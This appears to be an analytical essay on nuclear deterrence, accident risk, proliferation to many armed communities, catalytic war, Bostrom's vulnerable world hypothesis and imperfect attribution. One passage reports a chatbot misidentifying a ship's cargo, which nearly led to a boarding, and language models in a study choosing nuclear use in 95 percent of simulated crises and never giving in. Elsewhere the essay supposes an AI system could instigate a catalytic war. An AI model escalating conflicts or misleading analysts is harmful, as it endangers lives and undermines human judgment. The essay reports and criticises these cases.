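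In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian officials ended the routine flights of armed bombers that year, but Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly them over Thule in future crises.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful than Perrow. They studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their high reliability theory holds that an organization can come close to perfect safety if its leaders put safety first and it keeps backups for critical parts, learns from its mistakes, and trains its members in a strong culture of care.

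Sagan doubted that these methods would be enough. Backups can make a system harder to understand, as they did at Thule. Commanders can protect themselves by blaming accidents on operators, who then have reason to hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them. A close-knit culture can make people dismiss outsiders and cover up failures that would embarrass the organization. Aircraft carrier crews launch and land aircraft every day, which gives them a chance to correct small errors before they cause disasters. Nuclear forces also rehearse constantly, but they cannot practise responding to a real attack.

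### What failed, and what prevented disaster

Since no accidental nuclear war has happened, Sagan looked for evidence in near-misses, most fully in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Several occurred during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Sagan found that Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. No one responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for the start of an attack. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so they could launch without higher approval. After the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide this from senior commanders.

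On 28 October, the day the crisis ended, the North American air defence command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated such an attack, and officers in the control room thought it was real. They discovered the mistake only when Tampa did not explode, and the danger passed because nobody retaliated while they waited. The military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents. In November 1979 a training exercise accidentally entered the live warning system and showed American commanders what looked like a massive Soviet attack.

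The best-known false alarm occurred south of Moscow on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the warning and decided it was false. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar never confirmed the launches. Petrov's reasoning was good, but it would have led him to believe the warning if the same fault had produced five hundred missiles on his screen.

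On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed no one. India publicly admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An air force inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. The BrahMos had crashed less than four minutes after crossing the border. Sagan had warned that neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have very little margin for error from the start, whereas the superpowers had hours to check a warning in the bomber age.

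### Estimates of the yearly risk

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) how often a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis might lead to full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and assumed that a third of such events would start one. He put the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon between 0.1 and 0.5, and used the same range for the chance that its use would escalate to full-scale war. The yearly risk then lies between 0.06 × ⅓ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 and 0.06 × ⅓ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. The estimate includes wars that leaders choose during such a crisis, but leaves out wars that begin in any other way.

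In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the yearly probability that a false alarm would start a nuclear war. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must coincide to produce a disaster, and combined public records of American false alarms from the late 1970s and early 1980s with estimates of how often crises occur and how leaders would respond to a warning. Their estimates range from well under 0.1 percent to about 7 percent a year. The result depends heavily on whether leaders would ever launch on a false alarm in calm times, and there are no data on that.

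No such war has happened, but that does not narrow the range much. Washington and Moscow have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of inadvertent war had been 1 percent in each of those 77 years, they would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding it. The record is strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 4 percent. Over a century, though, a yearly risk of 0.02 percent adds up to about 2 percent, while a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to 63 percent.

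### Small forces and careful owners

Waltz doubted that new nuclear states would have more accidents than the old ones. He pointed out that relations among the Americans, Soviets and Chinese were at their worst when their forces were crude and presumably hard to control, yet all three kept control of them. He also thought that a small force is easier to look after than a large one. Perrow's theory partly supports him, because a community with ten warheads in two bunkers has no worldwide network of radars and bombers through which a failure could spread.

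Sagan treated the United States as a tough test of his argument, because a professional military under firm civilian control should have had fewer problems than most. But the country also kept a huge, complicated arsenal on alert for decades, which created unusually many opportunities for accidents. Its record is therefore a better guide to large arsenals than to small ones.

Small arsenals have dangers of their own. After the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design packed in so much uranium that a rifle bullet might have set it off. One inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. States that build weapons in secret avoid outside criticism of the weapons' safety and cannot run the full-scale tests that help engineers make a design safer. South African engineers judged that their country's first device could not meet the safety standards they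 were developing.

Political turmoil adds to the danger. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen ordered a missile with a live nuclear warhead to be fired 800 kilometres across China, because he thought the weapons programme needed a dramatic success to protect it from radicals. Waltz had asked whom the factions in a civil war would aim nuclear weapons at. Sagan objected that a gunfight at a storage site could cause an explosion even if nobody aimed the weapons at a target.

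The two men agreed more than their chapter titles suggest. Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like the newest nuclear states, with very few weapons, components stored separately, and civilians in charge of the warheads. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of their book in The National Interest, objects that this concedes the argument, because if good management can make nuclear forces safe, a well-managed nuclear world might be better than a non-nuclear one. But Sagan did not expect most organizations to manage their forces that well. He also thought outside help would do little, since efforts to strengthen civilian control, for example, are likely to work best in the countries that need them least.

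### Safety against readiness

Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, but most ways of achieving one make the other harder. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. Warheads stored apart from their missiles are fairly safe from accidents and theft, but an enemy may destroy them before anyone can assemble the weapons. Locks and codes guard against a rogue officer, but they may also stop a loyal one whose leaders are dead. Authorizing retaliation in advance, as Saddam Hussein did, makes it more certain but also lets more people start a war by mistake.

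Readiness raises r, the chance of retaliation in the deterrence condition, but with nuclear weapons this may add very little deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 10,000 if the victim retaliated, and q, the chance of identifying the attacker, is 0.9. If a force in safe storage has an r of 0.5, the attacker expects to lose 4,500, or 450 times the gain. High alert might raise r to 0.95 and the expected loss to 8,550, but the attacker was already deterred. If high alert also adds a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a mistaken launch, the owner accepts that risk for almost no benefit.

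This reasoning supports Waltz's view that a deterrent force should not have to fire early on a doubtful warning. It is less reassuring for a community that keeps its whole arsenal in one valley. If a surprise attack could destroy every warhead, r may be close to zero unless the community is prepared to launch on warning, which means relying on its sensors.

The better deterrence works, the more likely it is that any given alarm is false. If real attacks come once in a thousand years and serious false alarms once in ten, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. In a crisis, however, leaders have reason to think an attack is more likely, so a false alarm is harder to dismiss. Brinkmanship adds to the difficulty because its threats would not be credible if the arsenal were perfectly safe.

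A government could also raise r by leaving the decision to a machine, which would not have the survivors' reasons for holding back. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, so that its forces could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that artificial intelligence could make nuclear threats more effective. But a fully automatic system would also have no person who could doubt its sensors, as Petrov did.

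### Artificial intelligence in warning and advice

In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that putting AI into nuclear operations is not currently a priority for the US Defense Department. The department is more interested in using AI for intelligence and planning, as it did in the 2026 war with Iran. An intelligence error can still start a crisis, even if machines have no control over launches.

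AI may prevent some false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other systems could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Such software might have helped during the 1983 false alarm. But deciding whether a launch is an attack also requires political judgment, and engineers have no records of real nuclear attacks to train a system on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

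The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin are more concerned about the people who use these systems. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information, worsen their blind spots and speed up escalation.

An incident in the spring of 2026 lends some support to this concern. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed on CNN that an American intelligence report had wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified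 the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, says that the incident could have led to human extinction, but it relies on CNN's account and adds no independent confirmation. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but leaders on both sides would have had to make many more decisions before a nuclear exchange, and they would have had time to make them.

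A human was in charge at every stage. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) sees the episode as a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and overlook problems it has not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always hidden the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew it was new and unreliable. An officer who has worked for years with a system that is nearly always right may find it much harder to doubt.

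Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. In that study, Kenneth Payne had three models, since superseded, play rival nuclear powers. Most of the nuclear use was on the battlefield, and all-out attacks on cities were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to give in. These results count against the hope that such systems would show the caution Waltz expected of human leaders. But the models had no cities to lose, and they may have been imitating the fiction and strategic writing in their training data, in which crises often escalate. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do, but they are a good reason for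 governments not to rely on a model's advice in a crisis.

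## From a few nuclear states to hundreds of armed communities

The record of nuclear deterrence comes from a world that has never had more than about nine nuclear states. Forecasters have often expected more. According to a paper by Marisa from the early 1980s, many analysts thought 20 to 30 new nuclear states might appear by the end of the century. In 2000 there were eight nuclear states in total.

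Few states have nuclear weapons partly because the explosive material is hard to make. In *Implications of Nuclear Proliferation*, a study for a US State Department seminar in 1975–76, Colonel Donald O'Shei cited estimates that a country with a nuclear programme could build its first few bombs for $25 million to $50 million. But the three American plants that enriched uranium had cost more than $2 billion, and at one time they used over a tenth of the country's electricity. A catastrophic capability that needed no such plants could spread much further, perhaps to hundreds of holders.

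### Kaplan's unit veto system

The political scientist Morton Kaplan described a world of many armed actors in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). In this "unit veto" system, one of the book's six models of how states might be arranged, each actor can destroy any other that attacks it, so each can veto an attempt to conquer it. Kaplan expected the system to arise if nuclear weapons spread widely.

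In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, a 1958 review of the book, the economist Kenneth Boulding pointed out that no such system had ever existed among states. His closest example was the Wild West, where the Colt revolver, known as "the equalizer", had briefly produced something like it among individuals. Boulding wrote that even the smallest actor can destroy any other before being destroyed itself, but he did not specify whether it must fire first to do so. If it must, both sides in any quarrel have a reason to shoot first.

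Kaplan's later work was clearer on this point. Arı (1990), in *Morton A. Kaplan ve Uluslararası Politikada Sistem Yaklaşımı*, a Turkish study of the models, describes a system of about twenty nuclear powers, none of which can disarm another by striking first. A strike that goes to plan may badly weaken the victim, but the victim can still retaliate. Kaplan expected such a system to work as follows:

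- Fear of retaliation and escalation prevents nuclear war. Any wars are conventional, regional and limited, and a state that does use a nuclear weapon uses it as a warning or in limited retaliation.
- Few states try to dominate the rest, because dominance is so hard to achieve.
- Alliances are uncommon and have little to do with ideology, though states may form pacts to deter a nuclear aggressor.
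- A universal organization such as the United Nations has little influence, because nuclear states feel strong enough to refuse outside pressure, even from the organization itself.

The last point is the difficulty that Alexander's UniGov would face in enforcing the right of exit against armed communities.

Kaplan's system is stable largely because he assumed that every member has a force that can survive an attack. He claimed no more than that, and in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* (1961) he warned that such models yield conclusions only under stated conditions and at a high level of abstraction. One can use the unit veto model to work out how twenty states with secure forces might behave, but not whether twenty states, let alone two hundred communities, would obtain such forces.

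### The arithmetic of numbers

Among n holders there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair could go to war. Nine holders make 36 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. O'Shei called the danger a problem of simple probability and reported a comparison in which two nuclear states play international chess, four play bridge, five play poker, and a larger number play Russian roulette.

A single holder can cause some catastrophes, for example through an accident or a reckless ruler's decision. If each of n holders has an independent yearly chance p of starting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses a p of 0.1 percent.

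| Holders | Pairs | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 0.9% | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 2.0% | 63% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 18% | more than 99.9% |

The figure of 0.1 percent is only an illustration, though it falls within the range Hellman estimated for full-scale nuclear war between the superpowers. It may be too high for a typical small community with no major enemy. At a tenth of that risk, 200 holders would still have a combined 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, more than nine holders have in the table.

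The estimated risk is higher if the danger comes from pairs. A yearly risk of 0.025 percent for each pair also gives nine holders a total of about 0.9 percent. But 200 communities form 19,900 pairs, and the same risk per pair would make a catastrophe almost certain every year. This overstates the danger because most pairs have little to fight about, judging by Bailo and Goldsmith's scores. If each community had five serious rivals, there would be 500 dangerous pairs, and the yearly risk would be about 12 percent.

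The risks may also be linked. If many communities bought the same faulty sensor from one supplier, their sensors could all fail on the same day. Compared with independent faults, shared faults would concentrate the danger in fewer years but make those years much worse.

### Would each holder become more careful?

Waltz would have objected to keeping p the same as the number of holders grows. According to The National Interest's summary of his view, he thought a major war would be practically impossible in a world of many nuclear powers. An attacker in such a world has to worry about bystanders as well as its victim. Suppose each bystander has an independent 5 percent chance of retaliating on the victim's behalf. With nine holders, there are seven bystanders, and the chance that at least one retaliates is 30 percent. With 200 holders, there are 198 bystanders, and retaliation is practically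 certain.

Mutual deterrence would have to greatly reduce the risk from each holder. To keep the total risk at 0.9 percent a year, each holder's yearly chance of starting a catastrophe, p, must fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of holders. If the number of holders rises from nine to 200, p must drop from one in 1,000 to about one in 22,000. If p falls by less than that, the total risk rises even though every holder has become more careful.

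There is also an older argument for safety in numbers. The political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964) examined the classical belief that wars become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two great powers to several. They reasoned partly that a state has limited attention, so the more rivals it has, the less it can spend on quarrelling with any one of them. With 200 holders, each could give an average of only 1/199 of its attention to each of the others. If the risk in each pair falls in the same proportion, the total risk grows with the number of holders instead of the number of pairs, which is a large improvement but still an increase. Communities also don't spread their attention evenly, since Pakistan, for example, has far more reason to watch India than to watch Brazil.

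Waltz's argument also depends on whether bystanders would act. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, the strategist Herman Kahn (1962) doubted that they would. An aggressor could disarm its victim in a single surprise attack, and he thought other nations would be indignant but unlikely to start a nuclear war over something they could no longer prevent. The aggressor might even hold the surviving population hostage to discourage them.

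Adding bystanders may not make retaliation more likely, because each can hope that another will take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that every bystander would benefit if someone punished the attacker, and that whoever did so would give up half of that benefit. In the game's standard solution, bystanders cannot coordinate and all act with the same probability. The chance that nobody acts is then 25 percent with two bystanders and nearly 50 percent with 198. The assumption that each bystander would retaliate with a fixed probability of 5 percent therefore favours Waltz's argument. A pact that named in advance who must respond would reduce the problem, if its members kept their word.

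Kahn also saw reasons why p might rise. Moving armies takes time, which slows a quarrel between conventionally armed states. Nuclear powers can strike without that delay, and Kahn imagined a dispute over fishing rights that began with a nuclear explosion as a warning shot. More holders would also mean more military organizations, some of them badly trained or poorly disciplined, which adds to the dangers that Sagan later described. People who lived in constant fear might become apathetic, demand peace at any price or, in the worst case, prefer a fearful end to endless fear. Kahn thought that governments might turn to rigid despotism to keep the weapons from small groups, which could destroy the way of life that communities had armed themselves to protect.

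Kahn expected small wars and accidents to create pressure for reform before a general disaster, and he thought the world might have thirty or forty years before the system reached its breaking point. More than sixty years have passed, but this does not refute him, because the wide spread of weapons he had in mind never happened.

Even if Waltz was right about caution, some of the risk does not depend on it. Suppose that, of each holder's 0.1 percent annual risk, 0.08 percentage points come from attacks that fear of retaliation could prevent, and 0.02 from accidents and from people whom nothing deters. If the threat of retaliation prevented all of those attacks, 200 holders would still face a 3.9 percent chance of catastrophe each year, more than four times the original total for nine holders.

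### A simulated spread of nuclear weapons

No one has observed a rapid spread of nuclear weapons, so Richard Brody (1963) simulated one in *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology*. He used the Inter-Nation Simulation, in which people play the leaders of invented countries and programmed rules determine the consequences of their decisions. Each world had seven countries divided into two blocs, and at first only the leading country in each bloc had nuclear weapons. Partway through, the weapons spread to other countries. Brody ran the simulation more than a dozen times.

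After the spread, countries felt less threatened by the opposing bloc and more threatened by members of their own. The blocs loosened, and the smaller countries depended less on the bloc leaders. The decline in hostility between the blocs gives Waltz some support, and their loosening fits Kaplan's expectation that alliances would matter less in a world of many nuclear powers. The result is discouraging for small communities that would want a strong ally.

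The Inter-Nation Simulation was a rough guide to real politics. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, compared how countries' characteristics related to their behaviour in simulated and real nations. The simulation matched the real world in just under half of the relationships tested. Bremer's version, which replaced the players with programmed rules, matched it in about two-thirds. The simulated worlds were structurally closest to early nineteenth-century Europe, which a handful of states dominated, so they are much closer to Kaplan's balance of power than to a world of 200 armed communities.

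A later seven-player exercise, the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games*, was designed to study stability in a region where several states had acquired nuclear weapons. Its players are rational but may have different goals. The design assumes that calculations for two opponents are inadequate once coalitions can shift suddenly. Suppose three communities have ten warheads each. Each may feel safe from either of the others, but not from both together. With 200 nuclear-armed communities, each could face any of 19,701 possible alliances of two.

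### Small forces and their protectors

Kaplan's system requires every member to survive a first strike. Israel, the Mises Institute's example of a small state with a nuclear deterrent, is a rich country of about ten million people. Analysts widely believe its submarines can carry nuclear missiles. A community of fifty thousand could not build such a fleet. If it had two warheads and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one would survive would be 19 percent. With ten warheads, it would be 65 percent.

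The superpowers took time to solve this problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that American war plans leaned much more towards a preemptive strike before the mid-1960s, when both sides acquired reasonably secure second-strike forces. Missile submarines helped most, because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Keeping bombers in the air instead was expensive and raised the risk of accidents. A side could also protect its ability to retaliate by putting enough missiles in hardened silos, but that many missiles might let it disarm the other side.

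Bostrom calls a world without these solutions "safe first strike." Suppose submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whoever struck first would survive almost unharmed, or at least believe so, and the other side would be destroyed. Mutual fear could then start a war between two governments that both wanted peace. In the deterrence condition, r would be close to zero and B would be very large.

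Bostrom treats this as a counterfactual for the superpowers, but it may be the normal situation for small communities. Kahn thought that in such a world an aggressor might not need to attack. It could issue an ultimatum forcing its victim to give in or start a nuclear war, and most would give in. Others would foresee the danger and try to act first. Kahn observed that most people would rather be the executioner than the victim, though few want to be either.

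A community with a vulnerable force could look for a protector. The protector's promise has the same weakness as any threat of retaliation, and the weakness is worse here because the protector must risk its own cities for someone else's. If protection did work, the 200 communities might gather around ten strong ones. That would leave only 45 pairs of leading powers, and the relations among them could resemble the world Waltz had in mind. The small communities would give up some of their independence, since a protector will want some say over quarrels that could drag it into a war. If they also kept their own weapons, an accident could still happen in any of the 200 communities.

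### Catalytic war

A third party can set off a war between two others, which strategists call a catalytic war. Kahn asked how a nation should respond if missiles from submarines destroyed two of its cities and several other nations had submarines of the same type. If one of those nations was an obvious enemy, the victim would probably blame it, so the true attacker would be in less danger. The attacker could destroy one rival directly and the other through the victim's retaliation.

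A great power could use the same method to justify an attack on a small one. Kahn observed that it is very hard to make a small country look so threatening that others will accept an attack on it. Once the small country has nuclear weapons, the great power can arrange an "accident" in which the small country appears to have launched a missile, then disarm it by force. If the deception succeeds, many onlookers may approve of the attack.

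The opportunities for a third party to start a war between two others grow faster than the number of pairs. Each pair of holders has n − 2 possible instigators, so nine holders allow 252 combinations of two victims and an instigator, and 200 holders allow more than 3.9 million. The victim therefore has more suspects to consider. The instigator may not be a community. Kahn thought that private groups with suitcase bombs could start such a war, and an AI system might do so as well.

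Few of those combinations would be dangerous, because most communities would have no reason to want two others destroyed. Provoking such a war is also risky for the instigator, because the victim may identify it and retaliate, or the war may spread. The best protection is time to investigate, but only a victim with a secure force can safely take that time. If the survivors expect to lose their last warheads within the hour, they must choose a culprit at once. Vulnerable forces therefore make both preemption and catalytic war more likely.

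### The few who would destroy at any cost

Kahn worried that nuclear weapons might one day cost as little as $100,000, a sum that almost any dedicated member of the middle class in a rich country could save. Bostrom imagines a more extreme scenario, which he calls "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom supposes that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Physicists elsewhere would rediscover the method, so no government could keep it secret for long. Nobody could rid the world of glass and metal either, and many cities would be destroyed.

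Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting within their borders. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that involve vital national interests. Third, people's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. A world of armed communities with no authority above them would have the second feature by design and very probably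 the other two.

"Easy nukes" and "safe first strike" defeat deterrence in different ways. In "safe first strike", ordinary leaders attack because they have strong reasons to. In "easy nukes", only very unusual people would attack, but so many people have the means that some will. Such people may not care about C, so even certain retaliation might not deter them.

A weapon that is destructive enough could end civilization even if it is not very easy to make. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make a weapon. If they produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they produce a disease that can kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear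 and biological weapons.

The share of holders who cannot be deterred matters less when there are few holders. Suppose that one holder in a million would use a catastrophic capability regardless of the consequences. The chance of finding at least one such holder is about one in 110,000 among nine states and one in 5,000 among 200 communities. If ten million individuals had the capability, about ten of them would be willing to use it. On these numbers, going from nine states to 200 communities adds far less risk than going from communities to individuals.

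People would choose communities that share their beliefs, so a few hundred apocalyptic believers who now live scattered among neighbours and police could found one of their own. The right of exit could make this worse, because the moderates would be the first to leave. However, a community is harder to lead to destruction than a lone fanatic, because it needs technicians, guards and suppliers, any of whom might warn outsiders or refuse to cooperate.

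### Objections to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous and had seen no data series showing such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapons' killing power rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons roughly match the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

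This is a good reason to doubt that the world is already moving towards "easy nukes". It is a weaker reason to doubt Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns technologies nobody has invented yet. It also has little bearing on communities, which could supply the money and support teams that individuals lack.

Hanson also fears that unlikely but extreme scenarios will make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some extreme scenarios call for more government and others for less, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. He also thinks Bostrom should have looked for unfamiliar dangers in stronger government as well as unfamiliar benefits. The objection to extreme scenarios applies to both sides of the choice between a global restriction and mutual deterrence, since a lasting world tyranny is an extreme scenario too.

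In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković adds to Bostrom's argument more than he refutes it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which will be deadly. Ćirković replies that researchers can map how technologies build on one another, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. With such a map, people could identify the most dangerous inventions before anyone made them. Ćirković admits that the map would be extremely complex. In a world of independent communities, it would also have to be secret or widely trusted, because it would be just as useful to someone looking for a deadly invention.

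The second addition is that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates many of its members. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the suggestion is plausible. If communities may treat their members as they like, one that brutalizes its people could produce someone who wants revenge on everyone. Making it easy to leave that community might then protect other communities as well as the person who leaves.

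## Retaliation when the attacker cannot be identified

A community is also harder to deter if its victim might blame someone else for the attack. In the deterrence condition, halving q, the chance of identifying the attacker, halves the punishment that an attacker should expect. Nuclear strategists could often ignore this, because radars and satellites usually show where a missile came from. In 2010 William Lynn, the US deputy defence secretary, said that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. Pathogens and bombs in shipping containers don't show who sent them either.

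The condition also ignores how the chance of identifying one attacker depends on the others. A victim compares its suspects, so evidence against one community is less convincing if another attacks more often.

### A game with several suspects

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, analysed this problem as a game between one defender and n possible attackers. They had cyberattacks in mind, but nothing in the game depends on computers. It has two stages:

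1. With probability γ, one attacker, drawn at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. Otherwise nobody can attack.
2. The defender observes a signal, which stands for everything it learns about a possible attack, such as the target, the servers involved and the style of the code. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

One of the possible signals, the null signal, means business as usual, and the defender never retaliates after it.

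An attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so x measures the gain relative to the cost of retaliation. The defender loses K if someone attacks it. It gains y by retaliating against the guilty party, perhaps because this satisfies a desire for revenge or discourages later attacks. Since y is always smaller than K, the defender would rather avoid the attack than suffer it and retaliate. Retaliating against an innocent party yields y − 1, a net loss. Each attacker knows its own x and the defender knows its own y, but the other players know only how likely each value is.

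The defender retaliates against a suspect when its belief in that suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, for example, it requires 75 percent certainty. It forms the belief by Bayes' rule, which combines the signal with how readily each suspect attacks:

**belief that i attacked = γpᵢπᵢ ÷ [γΣpⱼπⱼ + (n − γΣpⱼ)π₀]**

Here pᵢ is the probability that suspect i takes an opportunity to attack, πᵢ is the probability of the observed signal if i attacked, and π₀ is the probability of that signal if nobody attacked. The sums run over all suspects.

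An attacker attacks when x exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its own chance of suffering retaliation. Only the increase counts, because a community that does nothing may still suffer retaliation by mistake. The defender can make three kinds of error:

- **False alarm:** the defender perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to enter its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
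- **Detection failure:** the defender misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. European security researchers eventually found the worm.
- **Misidentification:** the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, hackers stole data from American military networks. The trail led to Abu Dhabi, and investigators suspected Iraq. The US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

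### How one aggressor shelters another

Baliga and colleagues found that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too. To see why, suppose someone has attacked, the only suspects are communities A and B, and the signal names the right one 80 percent of the time. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 75 percent certain who attacked.

| | A and B attack equally often | A attacks four times as often as B |
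|---|---|---|
| Signal names A: chance that A is guilty | 80% | 94% |
| Signal names B: chance that B is guilty | 80% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, 80 of every 100 attacks come from A and 20 from B. The signal points to B after 16 of A's attacks and 16 of B's, so it is right only half the time when it points to B. The defender therefore never punishes B. B's chance of punishment after an attack has fallen from 80 percent to zero, even though the signal is as reliable as before and B has done nothing to hide its attacks.

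B now has reason to attack more, but only until it attacks three-quarters as often as A. At that point, a signal naming B is right 75 percent of the time, and any further increase would bring retaliation. The full game has only one equilibrium, rather than a runaway spiral of attacks, because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks compared with the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before.

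A defender that concentrates on its worst enemy invites attacks from everyone else. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Alexander Wolitzky, who helped develop the model, said that if the American government blames Russia and China for every cyberattack, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks".

The problem grows with the number of suspects. In the example, a signal naming B is four times as likely if B is guilty as if A is. That makes B 80 percent likely to be guilty if there are two equally active suspects, but only about 2 percent likely (4 in 203) if there are 200. To be 75 percent certain of B's guilt among 200 suspects, the defender would need evidence about 600 times as likely if B were guilty as if any other given community were.

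### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In the model, only some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence, though governments often assume that any improvement does. Reducing false alarms helps because the remaining warnings are more credible. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can tell who made the newly detected ones, or if its ability to tell attackers apart does not depend on how many attacks it detects. Missing an attack may even be better than detecting it and failing to suspect the culprit. The culprit goes unpunished either way, but a misleading signal also makes the evidence against everyone else less reliable.

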